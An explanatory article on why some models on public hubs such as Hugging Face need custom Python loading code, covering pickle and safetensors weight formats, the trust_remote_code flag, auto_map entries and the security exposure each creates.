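# Custom model-loading code on public model hubs: why some models need it and what it costs in security

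## What a model repository contains and how a model is loaded

A model hub is a website where people publish trained machine-learning models for others to download. The best known is the Hugging Face Hub, run by the American company Hugging Face. It held around 2.1 million models in January 2026, with thousands more arriving every day, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). Other hubs include ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. On the Hugging Face Hub, each model has its own repository, a folder that holds the model's files and a history of every change to them. Each fixed version of the folder is called a revision and is identified by a long string called the commit hash.

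A loader is a library function that fetches a repository's files and builds a working model from them. For language models, and for many models that handle images or sound, the loader usually comes from Transformers, an open-source Python library that Hugging Face maintains with outside contributors. The user only has to write one line of Python containing the repository's name.

Most repositories supply the loader with only data, namely the numbers the model learned in training and some settings. The code that uses those numbers to run the model is already on the user's machine, as part of the library. Some repositories also contain custom code, which consists of Python files by the model's author that the loader has to run on the user's machine to get the model working. This makes downloading a model much more like installing a program from a stranger.

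### The files in an ordinary repository

The repository for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model published by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, is fairly typical. It takes up 1.52 GB, nearly all of which is weights, the numbers learned in training. The configuration file, which names the model's architecture and gives its sizes, takes up 726 bytes, about one two-millionth of the total and less than the licence.

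A Transformers repository for a language model generally has most of the following files.

| File | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | The weights |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | For weights spread over several files, a list of which file holds which numbers |
| `config.json` | The configuration |
| `generation_config.json` | Defaults for producing text, such as how much randomness to use and when to stop |
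| `tokenizer.json` | The vocabulary |
| `tokenizer_config.json` | Markers with a special meaning, the longest input the model accepts, and the kind of tokenizer |
| `special_tokens_map.json` | Which special marker plays which role |
| `README.md` | A description for human readers |

The weights are stored as labeled tensors, which are grids of numbers. A human reader can tell roughly what a grid is for from a label such as `model.embed_tokens.weight`, but the label is only a name. Hugging Face's Transformers library splits the weights into several files by default once they pass 50 GB, according to *Loading models*, a guide in the library's documentation.

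A language model computes with numbers, so its repository includes tokenizer files for converting text. The tokenizer splits text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. This vocabulary must exactly match the one the model was trained with. With another model's vocabulary, the output would be nonsense even with intact weights, because the numbers would stand for the wrong pieces of text. Models for images or sound have a file of preprocessing settings instead.

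The configuration is a short list of names and values in JSON, a plain text format. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of a Llama-family model whose configuration lists the type `llama`, 32 layers, 32 attention heads in each layer (units that relate the tokens of a text to one another) and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The configuration doesn't specify what a layer does with its input. For a Llama model, the code that defines this is in the installed library, not in the repository. Wu's account is more accurate on this point than Hugging Face's, which calls the configuration the model's blueprint.

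### Architecture and checkpoint

An architecture is the sequence of computations that turns an input and the weights into an output. A checkpoint is one particular set of weights for an architecture. BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, is an architecture, and `google-bert/bert-base-uncased` on the Hub is one of its checkpoints. Other people have trained other checkpoints for it. In everyday use, "model" can mean either, as Hugging Face acknowledges, and this causes much of the confusion about what a download contains.

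A toy network in PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* illustrates the difference. Its first layer turns four numbers into two, its second turns those two into one, and between them the code replaces any negative number with zero. PyTorch, the numerical library on which Transformers runs, recommends saving only a network's learned numbers, which here means thirteen numbers under four labels. The step between the layers has no learned numbers, so the file does not record it. Someone who had the file without the code could work out the sizes of both layers but could not tell that the middle step existed. A program that left the step out would load the same thirteen numbers without an error but give different answers.

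Real architectures have many such steps, including the order of operations in a layer, the way the model represents word positions, and the rule that sends a token to one part of the network or another. Code defines all of these steps, so a checkpoint is usable only with a program that implements its architecture. Anyone downloading a checkpoint therefore needs to know where that program comes from.

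### How the loader builds the model

The code that implements a model's architecture usually comes from the library. Transformers contains implementations of hundreds of architectures, according to the library's front page (Hugging Face, *Transformers*). Each is a Python class, a template from which a program builds objects. An architecture has native support when the library's own reviewed code implements it.

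The loader first reads the model type from the configuration and looks it up in a table of supported types, which Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* sets out at length. The type `llama` maps to the Llama classes, and `bert` maps to the BERT classes. If the configuration gives no type, the loader tries to infer one from the repository's name. The user's choice of task determines which variant of the class is used, because one checkpoint can serve several tasks. The same Llama 2 weights, for example, can be loaded into separate classes for generating text, classifying text, and answering questions about a passage.

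Next the loader creates a model of that class with the sizes in the configuration. The model now has its complete structure, but its weights are random. The loader then reads the trained weights from the repository and uses each tensor's label to put it in the right place. Done naively, this requires memory for two full copies of the weights, one random and one trained. For large models, Hugging Face therefore offers a method that first builds the model with a place and a size for every tensor but no values, and fills in the values only as the trained weights are loaded. The tokenizer loads separately, through a similar lookup.

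The code that runs during this process belongs to a library that the user chose to install beforehand. The library's maintainers reviewed that code, and it is the same for everyone who has that version. The repository's author contributed a file of numbers and a few short text files. A malicious author could still train a model to give bad answers, which is a different problem, but the author's files should have no means of reading the user's documents or sending them elsewhere.

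### Two ways for a download to run code

That last sentence holds only if the weights contain nothing but numbers, and for years they often did not. PyTorch weights were usually stored in pickle, Python's older format for saved objects. Pickle can store almost any Python object, but Python has to rebuild arbitrary objects rather than copy them back from disk. A pickle file is therefore a list of instructions that Python carries out in order as it reads the file, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes. Some of these instructions import and call functions. Normally these are the functions that reassemble tensors, but a malicious file can call others while the weights are still loading, before the model has processed any input.

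Python's official *pickle* documentation warns that the format is not secure and that nobody should open a pickle file from an untrusted source. It also notes that reading untrusted JSON does not in itself create this danger, so a JSON configuration file is safer to receive. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier research on malicious pickle models in circulation, some of which gave an attacker remote control of the machine and some of which stole passwords or access keys.

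Hugging Face and PyTorch have both tried to make pickle safer. Hugging Face scans every pickle file uploaded to the Hub, lists the functions it imports and highlights suspicious ones, but warns users that the scan is not foolproof. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function by default permits only the operations needed to rebuild plain tensors and a few other simple types, and blocks all imports while it reads the file. This leaves fewer ways to attack, but PyTorch warns that a hostile file may still be able to crash the program or corrupt its memory. Users can also switch the restriction off, and PyTorch recommends doing so for old files that contain a whole saved model rather than just its numbers, which means trusting whoever made the file.

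Safetensors is the more thorough answer. Hugging Face designed the format to hold weights and no instructions. Each file starts with a JSON header of at most 100 MB, which gives the name, size and number type of each tensor, followed by the raw numbers. The loader copies or maps these numbers into memory and executes nothing from the file. PyTorch's *Safetensors* therefore states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. The program that reads the files can still have bugs, so Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside security audit. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They did find missing checks, which the developers then added. An audit cannot prove that no flaw remains, as EleutherAI points out, but a format this simple leaves far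 less room for mistakes than pickle does.

Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the Hugging Face Hub, as the company reported in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), and Transformers picks the safetensors version of the weights whenever a repository has one. Unsafe weights are mostly a solved problem for current models from well-known publishers, but not for older repositories.

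Custom code is a separate way for a repository to run code, and safetensors does not prevent it. The model's author puts ordinary Python files in the repository next to the weights, and the loader downloads and runs them like any other Python program. Anyone can read the files on the hub's website, and the loader is supposed to run them only if the user has turned on the trust flag, a setting that is off by default.

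Pickle files can contain a program only because pickle is a general-purpose format. Storing weights never required one, so a narrower format could remove that ability with almost no inconvenience to honest users. Custom model code has no such clean technical fix. A model with an unfamiliar architecture does need a program from its author, for the same reason that the toy network's thirteen numbers were useless without the step between the layers, and no format for storing weights can supply that program.

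A repository can therefore carry either risk without the other. If it holds old pickle weights for an architecture with native support, a user who refuses all custom code is still exposed to whatever the pickle file contains. Other repositories combine safetensors weights with custom code. A user's log in the forum post *When I load model* shows this with StableLM 2 Zephyr, a small language model from Stability AI. The download includes a 3.29 GB safetensors file, and the loader reports that the repository contains custom code which it must execute to load the model correctly. The "Safetensors" tag on a model's page describes the weights and is not evidence about the Python files in the same repository.

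In that log, the loader prompted the user with "Do you wish to run the custom code?" If the user answers yes, the author's files run with the same permissions as any other Python program the user starts, which normally include reading the user's files and using the network. Hugging Face advises answering yes only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read. If the user answers no, loading stops, and the user has to do without the model or find another way to run it, such as a version of the library that supports the architecture natively. A user who answers yes can limit the risk by fixing the exact revision and running the code on a machine, or in an isolated part of one, where it can do little harm. Which option is sensible depends first on whether the model needs its author's code at all.

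## Why weights and settings are sometimes not enough

A model needs its author's code when the library on the user's machine lacks some step of the model's architecture. The configuration can only select computations that the installed library already contains and set their sizes, so it cannot specify a new one.

Hugging Face's *Customizing models* uses ResNet, an image-recognition architecture, as an example. A ResNet repeats one kind of block many times, and its configuration names the kind. The example code accepts two names, `basic` and `bottleneck`, and links each to a Python class that does the arithmetic. Anyone can switch between them by changing one word of JSON. If a researcher invents another kind of block and puts its name in the configuration, the program will stop with an error because no class matches that name. The researcher has to write that class and distribute it to everyone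 who wants to load the model.

Whole architectures fail in the same way. In the forum thread *Fail to deploy newer models*, a user tried to load a DeepSeek model for images and text and got the error that Transformers "does not recognize this architecture". The message recommends upgrading the library, which often works, and NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* recommends the same for a later DeepSeek model. But sometimes no released version supports the architecture yet. In *The checkpoint you are trying to load has model type `hunyuan_v1_dense`*, xueyan1 (2025) got the error on 15 August 2025 with Transformers 4.55.2, the newest version that day.

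Other gaps cause no error. Hugging Face requires every configuration class to accept settings that the class does not define, so an unfamiliar setting can load normally even if no code uses it. The model then runs but performs the wrong computation.

### A worked example

Attention is how each token in a text takes in information from other tokens. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To set how much one token draws on another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This sum, called the dot product, is the second token's score. The model turns the scores into shares that add up to 100% and mixes the tokens' values in those proportions.

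Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) and their tokens are three positions apart. Their plain dot product is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. It would also be 1 if the tokens were three thousand positions apart, because a plain dot product does not depend on word order. Most architectures therefore add a rule for position.

One such rule rotates every query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If a query and a key both start as (1, 0) and the angle is 0.5 radians per position, a key at position 0 doesn't change, while a query at position 3 rotates by 1.5 radians to (cos 1.5, sin 1.5), or about (0.07, 1.00). Their dot product is cos(1.5), about 0.07. It would be the same for a key at position 10 and a query at position 13, because it depends only on the difference between the two angles. Most current language models use a version of this rule, called rotary position embeddings, with longer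 vectors whose parts rotate at different speeds.

Another rule leaves the vectors unchanged and subtracts a penalty for distance from the score. With a penalty of 0.25 per position, a score of 1 at a distance of 3 positions becomes 1 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.25. BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, uses this kind of penalty.

The differences carry through to the output. Suppose that the token can draw only on itself and on the token three positions back, and that its own key is also (1, 0). Its score with itself is 1 under every rule, because the distance is zero. To get the shares, the model raises the number *e* to each score and divides by the total. (Real models also scale the scores first, which this example leaves out.)

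| Rule | Score for the token three positions back | That token's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 1 | 50% |
| Rotation by 0.5 radians per position | 0.07 | 28% |
| Penalty of 0.25 per position | 0.25 | 32% |

All three models have identical weights because the rotation and the penalty, like the middle step of the toy network, involve no learned numbers. The same file would therefore load into any of the three programs, but a trained model works properly only with the rule it was trained with.

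The constants 0.5 and 0.25 could go in the configuration, but the instructions to take a cosine or to subtract a multiple of the distance have to be in code. If the library contains both formulas, a setting can choose between them. DeepSeek-V3's configuration has a yes-or-no setting like this, which determines how the numbers in a vector pair up for rotation. It works only because someone has already programmed both arrangements. If a library lacks the penalty formula, no setting can turn it on.

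### Parts that commonly need code

Researchers often change these rules. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Hugging Face's announcements, lists more than a dozen new models that Transformers began to support natively in October 2026 alone. Many of them needed new code in the library, which a user with the September version doesn't have.

Attention varies a great deal between models. Ling 3.0 Flash, a language model from InclusionAI, alternates five layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a recent method, with one layer of multi-head latent attention. In Flint, a model from Recursive, most layers attend only to the current token and the 512 before it, while the rest attend to the whole text. A configuration can store the number 512, but code has to apply the window and arrange the layers.

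Position rules can also differ within one model. Flint's windowed layers use rotary embeddings, while its full-attention layers use no position encoding. Most models number their tokens in a single sequence, but MiniCPM-V 4.7, which handles images and video, lays images out on a two-dimensional canvas and gives each visual token a time, a height and a width. These coordinates preserve the relative positions of the pieces of an image and the order of video frames. A library that supported only single position numbers would need new code to assign and use all three coordinates.

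Expert routing is another frequent source of new code. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel sub-networks, or experts, in each layer and sends each token to only a few of them. Kolibri 1, a German and English model from Aleph Alpha, sends each token to 6 of 384 experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. It scores the experts with the sigmoid function, which maps each raw score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Many older models use softmax, which scales the scores together so that they add up to 1. If two experts have raw scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives them 88% and 12% of the output. Sigmoid gives 0.88 and 0.50, or 64% and 36% if the model rescales them to add up to 1. The same weights therefore produce different output depending on which function the code uses.

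Some repositories need custom code outside the network. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came with a tokenizer written in Python. In July 2026 a contributor proposed a standard tokenizer file that would load without the trust flag, and another user tested it and reported the results in a Hugging Face discussion. The two tokenizers produced the same numbers on 1,016 strings of English, Chinese, program code and random characters. But the standard version could not format a conversation, because the rules for laying out messages, images and tool calls were in the Python code and nobody had rewritten them as a template. It also ignored an option that makes the tokenizer treat control markers in a user's text as ordinary characters, so text that looked like an end-of-message marker became a real one. The tester advised keeping the custom tokenizer as the default until the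 standard one could match it on these points.

The vocabulary in this case was plain data, and only the procedures around it needed code. A model and its tokenizer can also get native support at different times. Transformers already supported the earlier Kimi K2.5 to K2.7 models natively while their official repositories still lacked the correct standard tokenizer, and Hugging Face pointed users to a converted copy in another repository.

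Image preprocessing is also split between settings and code. UltraVBERT, a model for searching scanned documents, cuts each page into tiles of 512 pixels and adds a view of the whole page. It then merges every 4 × 4 block of image patches into one token, so each tile becomes 64 tokens. Users who want more detail can raise the default cap of 27 tiles in the configuration, but the cutting and merging are done in code.

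Finally, some code is written for a particular chip. A kernel is a small program that performs one model operation quickly on a given type of hardware. Kernels usually compute the same thing as ordinary library code, so many models can run without them, but more slowly. Transformers 5.20 added an option to fall back to the original implementation when a kernel fails to load. Other models need special operations to fit in memory. Arctic, a language model from the data company Snowflake, has 480 billion parameters (learned numbers), which would take up 960 GB at the usual 16 bits each, more than the 640 GB on a machine with eight of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 processors. Snowflake (2024) still recommends such a machine, and its example code uses DeepSpeed, a separate open-source library, to compress the weights to 8 bits. The user has to install DeepSpeed alongside Transformers.

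### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek-V3 combines several of these changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 27 December 2024, then in January 2025 released R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture but different weights. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

DeepSeek-V3's attention method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. A model generating text normally stores the keys and values of all previous tokens to avoid recomputing them. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3*, the model has 128 attention heads in each layer, with 192 numbers per key and 128 per value. Storing them in full would take 128 × (192 + 128) = 40,960 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's method instead stores 576 numbers, a compressed list of 512 plus 64 that carry the position, and derives the keys and values from them. The configuration contains these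 sizes, but the code has to define how the compression works and how the model uses the result.

Routing takes several steps too. The first three layers have no routing. Each later layer has 256 experts in 8 groups of 32, and for each token the model selects 4 groups, then picks 8 experts from them. A shared expert also processes every token. The configuration lists all these numbers but does not define how to score a group. The score could come from the group's best expert or from the sum of its best few, and different scoring methods would send tokens to different experts.

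When V3 came out, Transformers had no classes for any of this. Siddiq and colleagues reproduce the start of a Python file from R1's repository, where DeepSeek extends the library's general configuration class with its own, `DeepseekV3Config`, so even the code that reads the settings came from DeepSeek. In its instructions, copied on a Chinese site, DeepSeek warned that Transformers did not yet support V3 directly. It pointed users to its own demonstration program and to other software for running models, including vLLM, whose developers had written their own support for the architecture.

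Current versions of Transformers support DeepSeek-V3 and R1 natively. Hugging Face added the architecture on 28 March 2025, three months after V3's release, in a special version announced in *Deepseek v3 (based on 4.50.3)*. The library now includes a `DeepseekV3Config` class, and the documentation's example loads R1 without the trust flag. In January 2026, Siddiq and colleagues still showed R1 loading with the flag on, although users with an up-to-date library no longer needed it.

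The native version differed from DeepSeek's design. Hugging Face lists several limitations in its documentation and invites outside programmers to fix them. The code used what Hugging Face calls "naive" attention, "so not really MLA" (multi-head latent attention), and it processed the experts in a loop instead of together. Native code can therefore give the right answers but use more memory or time than other software. This can be a reason to run the model in a different program, even when the trust flag is no longer necessary.

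### Whether such models can be serialized

Serializing a model means saving it in a form that another program can use to rebuild it. Siddiq and colleagues write that new components such as custom attention "cannot be easily serialized without accompanying executable code". Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that code is unavoidable for such mechanisms. They contrast these models with early neural networks, which used standard layers that a configuration could fully describe.

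Whether weights and configuration are enough to load a model depends on the version of the library. On 27 March 2025, a user of Transformers needed DeepSeek's Python files to load R1. A day later, a new version of the library could load the same weights with its own code. Early networks needed code too, but a configuration seemed to describe them completely because everyone already had the code for their layers.

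A program can also save a computation that the library has no name for by recording it as a graph, a list of basic operations such as multiplication, addition and cosine, together with which result feeds into which. The rotation rule from the worked example needs a handful of these operations. As Hugging Face explains, ONNX, a widely used graph format, standardizes the operations, so any software that implements them can run a new combination without the author's Python. Hugging Face's *Exporters* documents tools that convert Transformers models to ONNX, to a format for phones and other small devices, or to a standalone PyTorch program.

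The export tools are experimental, and a few models cannot be exported with them. FlashAttention, a popular fast implementation of attention, does not work with any of the three formats, so the user has to switch to another implementation before exporting. An exported graph also needs the receiving software to supply its basic operations. For instance, one program for small devices lacks an operation that Transformers uses to run many experts at once, so the export tool has to substitute another.

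An author can share a new architecture without a Python file if it can be expressed in operations that the receiving software already has, so it is wrong to claim that every new architecture needs one. Siddiq and colleagues' milder wording, "cannot be easily serialized", is more accurate, because exporting a graph takes work and loses some of what makes the Python version useful.

### Why authors still publish Python

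Models often need custom code because the library doesn't yet support their architecture when they are released. Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers* describes four routes for a new architecture. An author who wants native support on release day can write to Hugging Face a few weeks ahead and work with its staff on a private copy of the library. Models in high demand usually get support within a week of release, even if the author never contacts Hugging Face. Less popular ones wait until Hugging Face's staff or outside contributors have time. The author can also put Python files in the model's repository and publish at once, with no review by the library's maintainers.

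Hugging Face says this last route has the least friction and that popular models often move into the library later. The other routes depend on reviewers, who are short of time. In the same guide, Hugging Face says that contributions written by AI coding agents are overwhelming the project, and it asks first-time contributors not to use such agents for now. A small research group with an unusual model could wait indefinitely for a review. Users are affected too. In *Is there no way I can use trust_remote_code=False?* (Calvinnncy97), a user who did not want to run a model's custom code asked for an alternative and was told to submit the model to Transformers, which requires programming.

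Python code is also easier to build on than an exported graph. People who download a model often want to fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data, or give it a different task. Hugging Face's ResNet guide shows how little work this takes in Python by defining two classes that use the same underlying network. One returns the network's internal description of an image. The other returns a label for the image and, during training, the size of the error, which is enough to make it work with the library's standard training program. An exported graph records the operations for one particular use, so a researcher who wanted to replace a layer or try a different attention rule would normally go back to the Python code.

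Code used to train a model must compute the model's answer and also work out how the error would change with each weight. An implementation that computes answers correctly can still get the second calculation wrong. Transformers 5.20 restricted a fast rotary kernel to running models because the kernel gave incorrect results in training.

Graphs also have difficulty with branches that depend on the input. PyTorch gives the example of a three-line Python function that returns the sines of its inputs if their sum is above zero, and their cosines otherwise. The export tool has to record the operations before the model receives its inputs, so it cannot determine which branch to keep and stops with an error. If a fixed value, such as a configuration setting, decides the branch, the tool can "burn in" the value, in PyTorch's words, and record only the operations that follow from it. For branches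 that depend on the input, PyTorch provides special operators that store both branches in the graph, but the author has to rewrite the model to use them.

Generating text also requires running the model in a loop. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass and then produces new tokens one at a time, with different inputs in each phase. Hugging Face's export tool saves the two phases as separate graphs, and the user has to write the program that runs them in turn. A model written as a Transformers class can use the library's existing generation code instead.

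Even when custom code isn't malicious, it can break when other people change the library it depends on. Hugging Face says that publishing only on the Hub can be more fragile. On 26 October 2026, it released Transformers 5.21, which changed how configuration classes handle a setting for rotary embeddings. Classes that assigned this setting during initialization no longer worked properly, and models with custom code failed to load in vLLM. Hugging Face apologized and released a fix three days later. Native code can break too, but the maintainers can test and update it with the rest of the library, which they cannot do for Python files in other people's repositories.

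### Snowflake Arctic and the forked library

Snowflake at first chose another way to deliver the code for Arctic, a model it released on 24 April 2024. Arctic needed new code because of its unusual design, which passes every token through both an ordinary network of 10 billion parameters and 2 of 128 experts with 3.66 billion parameters each. Each token therefore uses about 17 billion of the model's 480 billion parameters.

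At launch, Snowflake (2024) told users of its Arctic model to install the company's fork of Transformers, a modified copy of the whole library that included Arctic. Snowflake presented the fork as a stopgap while it worked with the library's maintainers to add the model to the official version. Under later instructions, users could instead install the official library, version 4.39 or newer, and load the model with the trust flag on, which ran Python files from Arctic's own repository.

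A fork includes the model's architecture in the installed library, so the model loads as if it were natively supported, with no prompt about custom code. But the user still agrees to run the publisher's code, and more of it than with custom code in the model's repository. The fork replaces the official library for every program that shares the Python installation, even those that load unrelated models, and it gets security fixes only when its publisher copies them over. Snowflake's install command named a branch of the fork, not a fixed version, so two people who ran it on different days could get different code. Custom code in the repository affects only the programs that load that model, and the official library stays in place and can be updated as usual.

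For this reason, someone checking whether a colleague loaded a model safely needs to know where the library came from as well as whether the trust flag was off. The change to custom code did limit Arctic's users, because Hugging Face's hosted service for running models did not accept models that needed such code. vLLM has its own implementation of Arctic, so people who run the model there can use code from vLLM's developers for the network itself.

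## What happens when custom code is allowed to run

An author who publishes custom code uploads the Python files and records which class in them the loader should use. On the user's machine, the loader finds that record, checks that the user has allowed the code to run, and turns the files into a working model.

### How an author publishes the code

In the ResNet example from Hugging Face's guide, the author writes two Python files. `configuration_resnet.py` defines a configuration class, `ResnetConfig`, which has nine settings with default values, including the number of blocks in each of the network's four stages and the number of labels the model can choose from. `modeling_resnet.py` defines the model classes, which build a network from those settings. This file is short because it imports the ResNet layers from timm, a library of image models, so everyone who loads the model needs timm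 too. The author's classes extend general Transformers classes, which provide the functions for saving, loading and uploading.

The author then registers the classes. Transformers has two functions for this, with easily confused names. `register` adds a class to the loader's lookup table, but only in the author's own running program. `register_for_auto_class` prepares the class for other people to use. When the author next saves the model, the library copies the Python file that defines the class, and any neighboring files it imports, into the model's folder and adds an `auto_map` entry to the configuration. One more command uploads the folder to the Hub.

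For the ResNet model, the entry looks like this:

```json
"auto_map": {
  "AutoConfig": "configuration_resnet.ResnetConfig",
  "AutoModel": "modeling_resnet.ResnetModel",
  "AutoModelForImageClassification":
    "modeling_resnet.ResnetModelForImageClassification"
}
```

The left side lists the loader's standard class names, which users type in their own programs, and the right side lists the author's files and the classes inside them. If a user asks for `AutoModelForImageClassification`, the loader looks in `modeling_resnet.py` for the class named on the right. The entry is ordinary JSON and harmless to read, but unlike the other settings, it names code for the loader to fetch.

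That program can be in a different repository from the weights, because an `auto_map` entry can start with another repository's name. Hugging Face allowed this to avoid duplicating the same code in many repositories, according to its *pypi transformers 4.29.0*, a copy of release notes from 2023. Since version 4.29.0, loading a model with custom code also records in its configuration where the code came from. A repository with no Python files can therefore still need custom code, so checking for it means reading `auto_map`, not the list of files.

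### The check

In a July 2026 installation of Transformers, the source file *auto factory* (Hugging Face, 2021) selects the class, and *dynamic module utils* (Hugging Face, 2021) checks for permission, then fetches and runs the author's files. A 2025 copy of the second file, *dynamic_module_utils.py* (Hugging Face, 2021), has the same loading steps.

The loader downloads the configuration first and looks for `auto_map`. If there is an `AutoConfig` entry, the class that interprets the settings may be custom, so the loader needs permission before it has finished reading the configuration. It then looks for an entry that matches the class the user requested and checks for permission again. It does not save the answer typed at the first check, so a user may have to answer the same question twice.

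What happens next depends on the trust flag and on whether the library supports the architecture natively. Hugging Face documents the flag's default as `False`, but in the source code the flag can also be unset, which has a different effect. The outcomes below are for a repository with a matching `auto_map` entry.

| `trust_remote_code` | Architecture with native support | Architecture without native support |
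|---|---|---|
| Not set | The library's code runs, with no prompt | The loader asks the user |
| `False` | The library's code runs | Loading stops with an error |
| `True` | The author's code runs | The author's code runs |

As the bottom row shows, turning the flag on makes the loader use the author's code even when the library has its own. The exception is a class that the user's program has registered for the architecture, which takes priority. A script written for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, when the flag was necessary, can therefore still be running DeepSeek's Python files long after native support arrived. In May 2025, one of the library's maintainers suggested that the flag might need another value, `if_needed`, which would use custom code only where the library had no code of its own. The July 2026 version does not include this value.

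When the loader does prompt the user, the user has 15 seconds to answer. Pressing Enter without typing anything counts as no. If nobody answers, as in a program that runs unattended, loading stops with an error. On systems that lack the timer needed for the prompt, such as Windows, loading stops without one. The error message includes the repository's address, so that the user can inspect the code, and instructions for turning on the flag.

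The 2025 version of the prompt gave only the address of the repository the user had named. If the code was stored elsewhere, a user who followed the link to check it would have looked in the wrong place. The 2026 version names and links to the repository that contains the code, then repeats the standard line with the address of the model's own repository, so the first link is the one for reading the code before agreeing.

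The check also applies to a model in a folder on the user's own disk, so downloading the files beforehand does not avoid it. This makes sense because the folder may hold the same files as the Hub.

### From download to running code

Once it has permission, the loader splits the `auto_map` entry into a file name and a class name and downloads the file, unless an up-to-date copy is already on the machine. It then scans the file's text for imported packages. If any are missing, loading stops with an error that lists them and gives a command for installing them. The loader doesn't install anything itself. A user should check the packages before running the command, because the model's author chose them and installing them adds more third-party code to the machine.

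Custom code often spans several files. If `modeling_resnet.py` imports `configuration_resnet.py` from the same repository, the loader downloads that file too, then whatever that file imports, and so on. Someone who reads only the files listed in `auto_map` can therefore miss some of the code that will run.

The loader next copies the files into the module cache, a folder on the user's disk from which Python can import them. By default it is a folder called `modules` inside Hugging Face's general cache, and the user can move it. Within it, the loader sorts the files by repository and commit hash. For the ResNet example, the path would look like this, with the hash shortened:

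`transformers_modules/sgugger/custom_hyphen_resnet50d/ed94a7c6…/modeling_resnet.py`

The loader spells out the hyphen in `custom-resnet50d` because hyphens aren't valid in Python module names. Each commit hash has its own folder, which keeps versions of the code separate. The cached files also serve as a record that someone can read to check how a colleague loaded a model. That record may not be reliable if the code is malicious, because the code could edit or delete its own files after running.

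If the loader has downloaded new Python files and the user has not pinned a revision, it prints a warning that a new version was downloaded and that the user should check it for malicious code. It then runs the code immediately without waiting for a response, so in practice the user can only check the code after it has started running.

Then the loader imports the file, which is when the author's code first runs. Python executes the file from top to bottom to create its functions and classes. A class definition is an instruction that creates the class when Python reaches it, and any other instruction at the top level of the file runs as well. If `modeling_resnet.py` had a line above the class definition that printed a greeting, the greeting would appear at this step, even if the user never used the model. A line that read a file or opened a network connection would run too.

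The loader runs the author's code to get the model class, and only then opens the weights. Someone who starts to load a very large model and cancels while the weights are still downloading has therefore already run that code. Loading only the configuration or the tokenizer can also run custom code, if the repository has custom classes for them.

Custom code runs inside the user's own Python process, so it can access the user's files and the network. It can also read the program's environment variables, where people often keep passwords and access keys, and anything else the program has in memory, such as a private dataset or another model. Python doesn't isolate imported files from one another, so custom code can also change the behavior of libraries that are already loaded.

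Once it has the class, the loader creates the model and fills in the weights. The author's code runs both when the network is built and when it is used. Every image given to the ResNet model passes through a function in `modeling_resnet.py`, and in an online service this would include every customer's input. Custom code that did nothing suspicious during loading could still do harm later, when it receives real data.

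### What the flag does not do

The trust flag decides whether the custom code is imported but does not affect how it runs afterwards. It does not put the code in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. It also does not let a user allow some actions and block others, such as allowing calculations but not network access.

The flag does not trigger a security inspection either. The loader examines the author's files only by checking for missing packages and computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the files' contents. It uses the hash to detect whether the files have changed since it last imported them in the same process, and runs them again if they have. It doesn't compare the hash with a list of approved code. Hugging Face does scan Hub repositories for malware, but it still tells users to take extra care with custom models, and the loading steps above don't use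 the malware scan's results.

Permission to run custom code also covers the other files that the author's code imports, and code in another repository if `auto_map` points to one. In that case, fixing the model's revision does not fix the code's revision, which has a separate setting. A program that always passes `True` for the flag also gives the same permission to any repository whose name it later receives.

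The `trust_remote_code` flag matters for the `Auto` classes, which use the configuration to look up the right code. It has no effect when a user names a specific library class, such as `LlamaForCausalLM`, because there is nothing to look up. A 2022 change, Hugging Face's *Accept `trust_remote_code` and ignore it in `PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained`*, made such classes accept the flag without acting on it. Finding `trust_remote_code=True` in a script is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not prove that custom code ran.

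The flag protects users only if every route to the author's code goes through the check. Some routes have bypassed it. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) describes one such flaw, which let the downloaded code run with the user's full privileges and no sandbox.

### Other parts that can carry code

Hugging Face began the source file for loading custom code in 2021 and has since extended the mechanism beyond model classes. Its *custom models* change, which introduced the first guide to the feature, added support for configurations and tokenizers. The early guide listed feature extractors and processors, which prepare images, sound and other inputs, as "coming soon". The tokenizer loader in Transformers imports the same function that fetches and runs custom model classes, as an older copy in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.models.auto.tokenization_auto* (2018) shows. A tokenizer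 written in Python, like the one for Kimi K3, therefore gets the same access to the machine as a custom model's code.

On 15 May 2025, Gante (2025), in *[generate] Run custom generation code from the Hub*, also let repositories supply their own generation methods. A language model scores every possible next token, and a generation method picks one based on those scores and determines when to stop. An author might use a custom method to keep a model reasoning when it is uncertain, or to take it back a few steps when it gets stuck.

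Unlike a custom model class, custom generation code works with other people's models. Gante's example loads a small Qwen model with the library's own code and no trust flag, then generates text with a procedure from a different repository. That second step requires the flag. Someone who checks only how a program loads its model would miss this custom code, because the program doesn't load it until it generates text.

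For about the first year, the library required the `trust_remote_code` flag for generation code on the Hub but not for generation code in a local folder, which it treated as trusted. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* extended the requirement to local folders, matching the existing rule for model classes.

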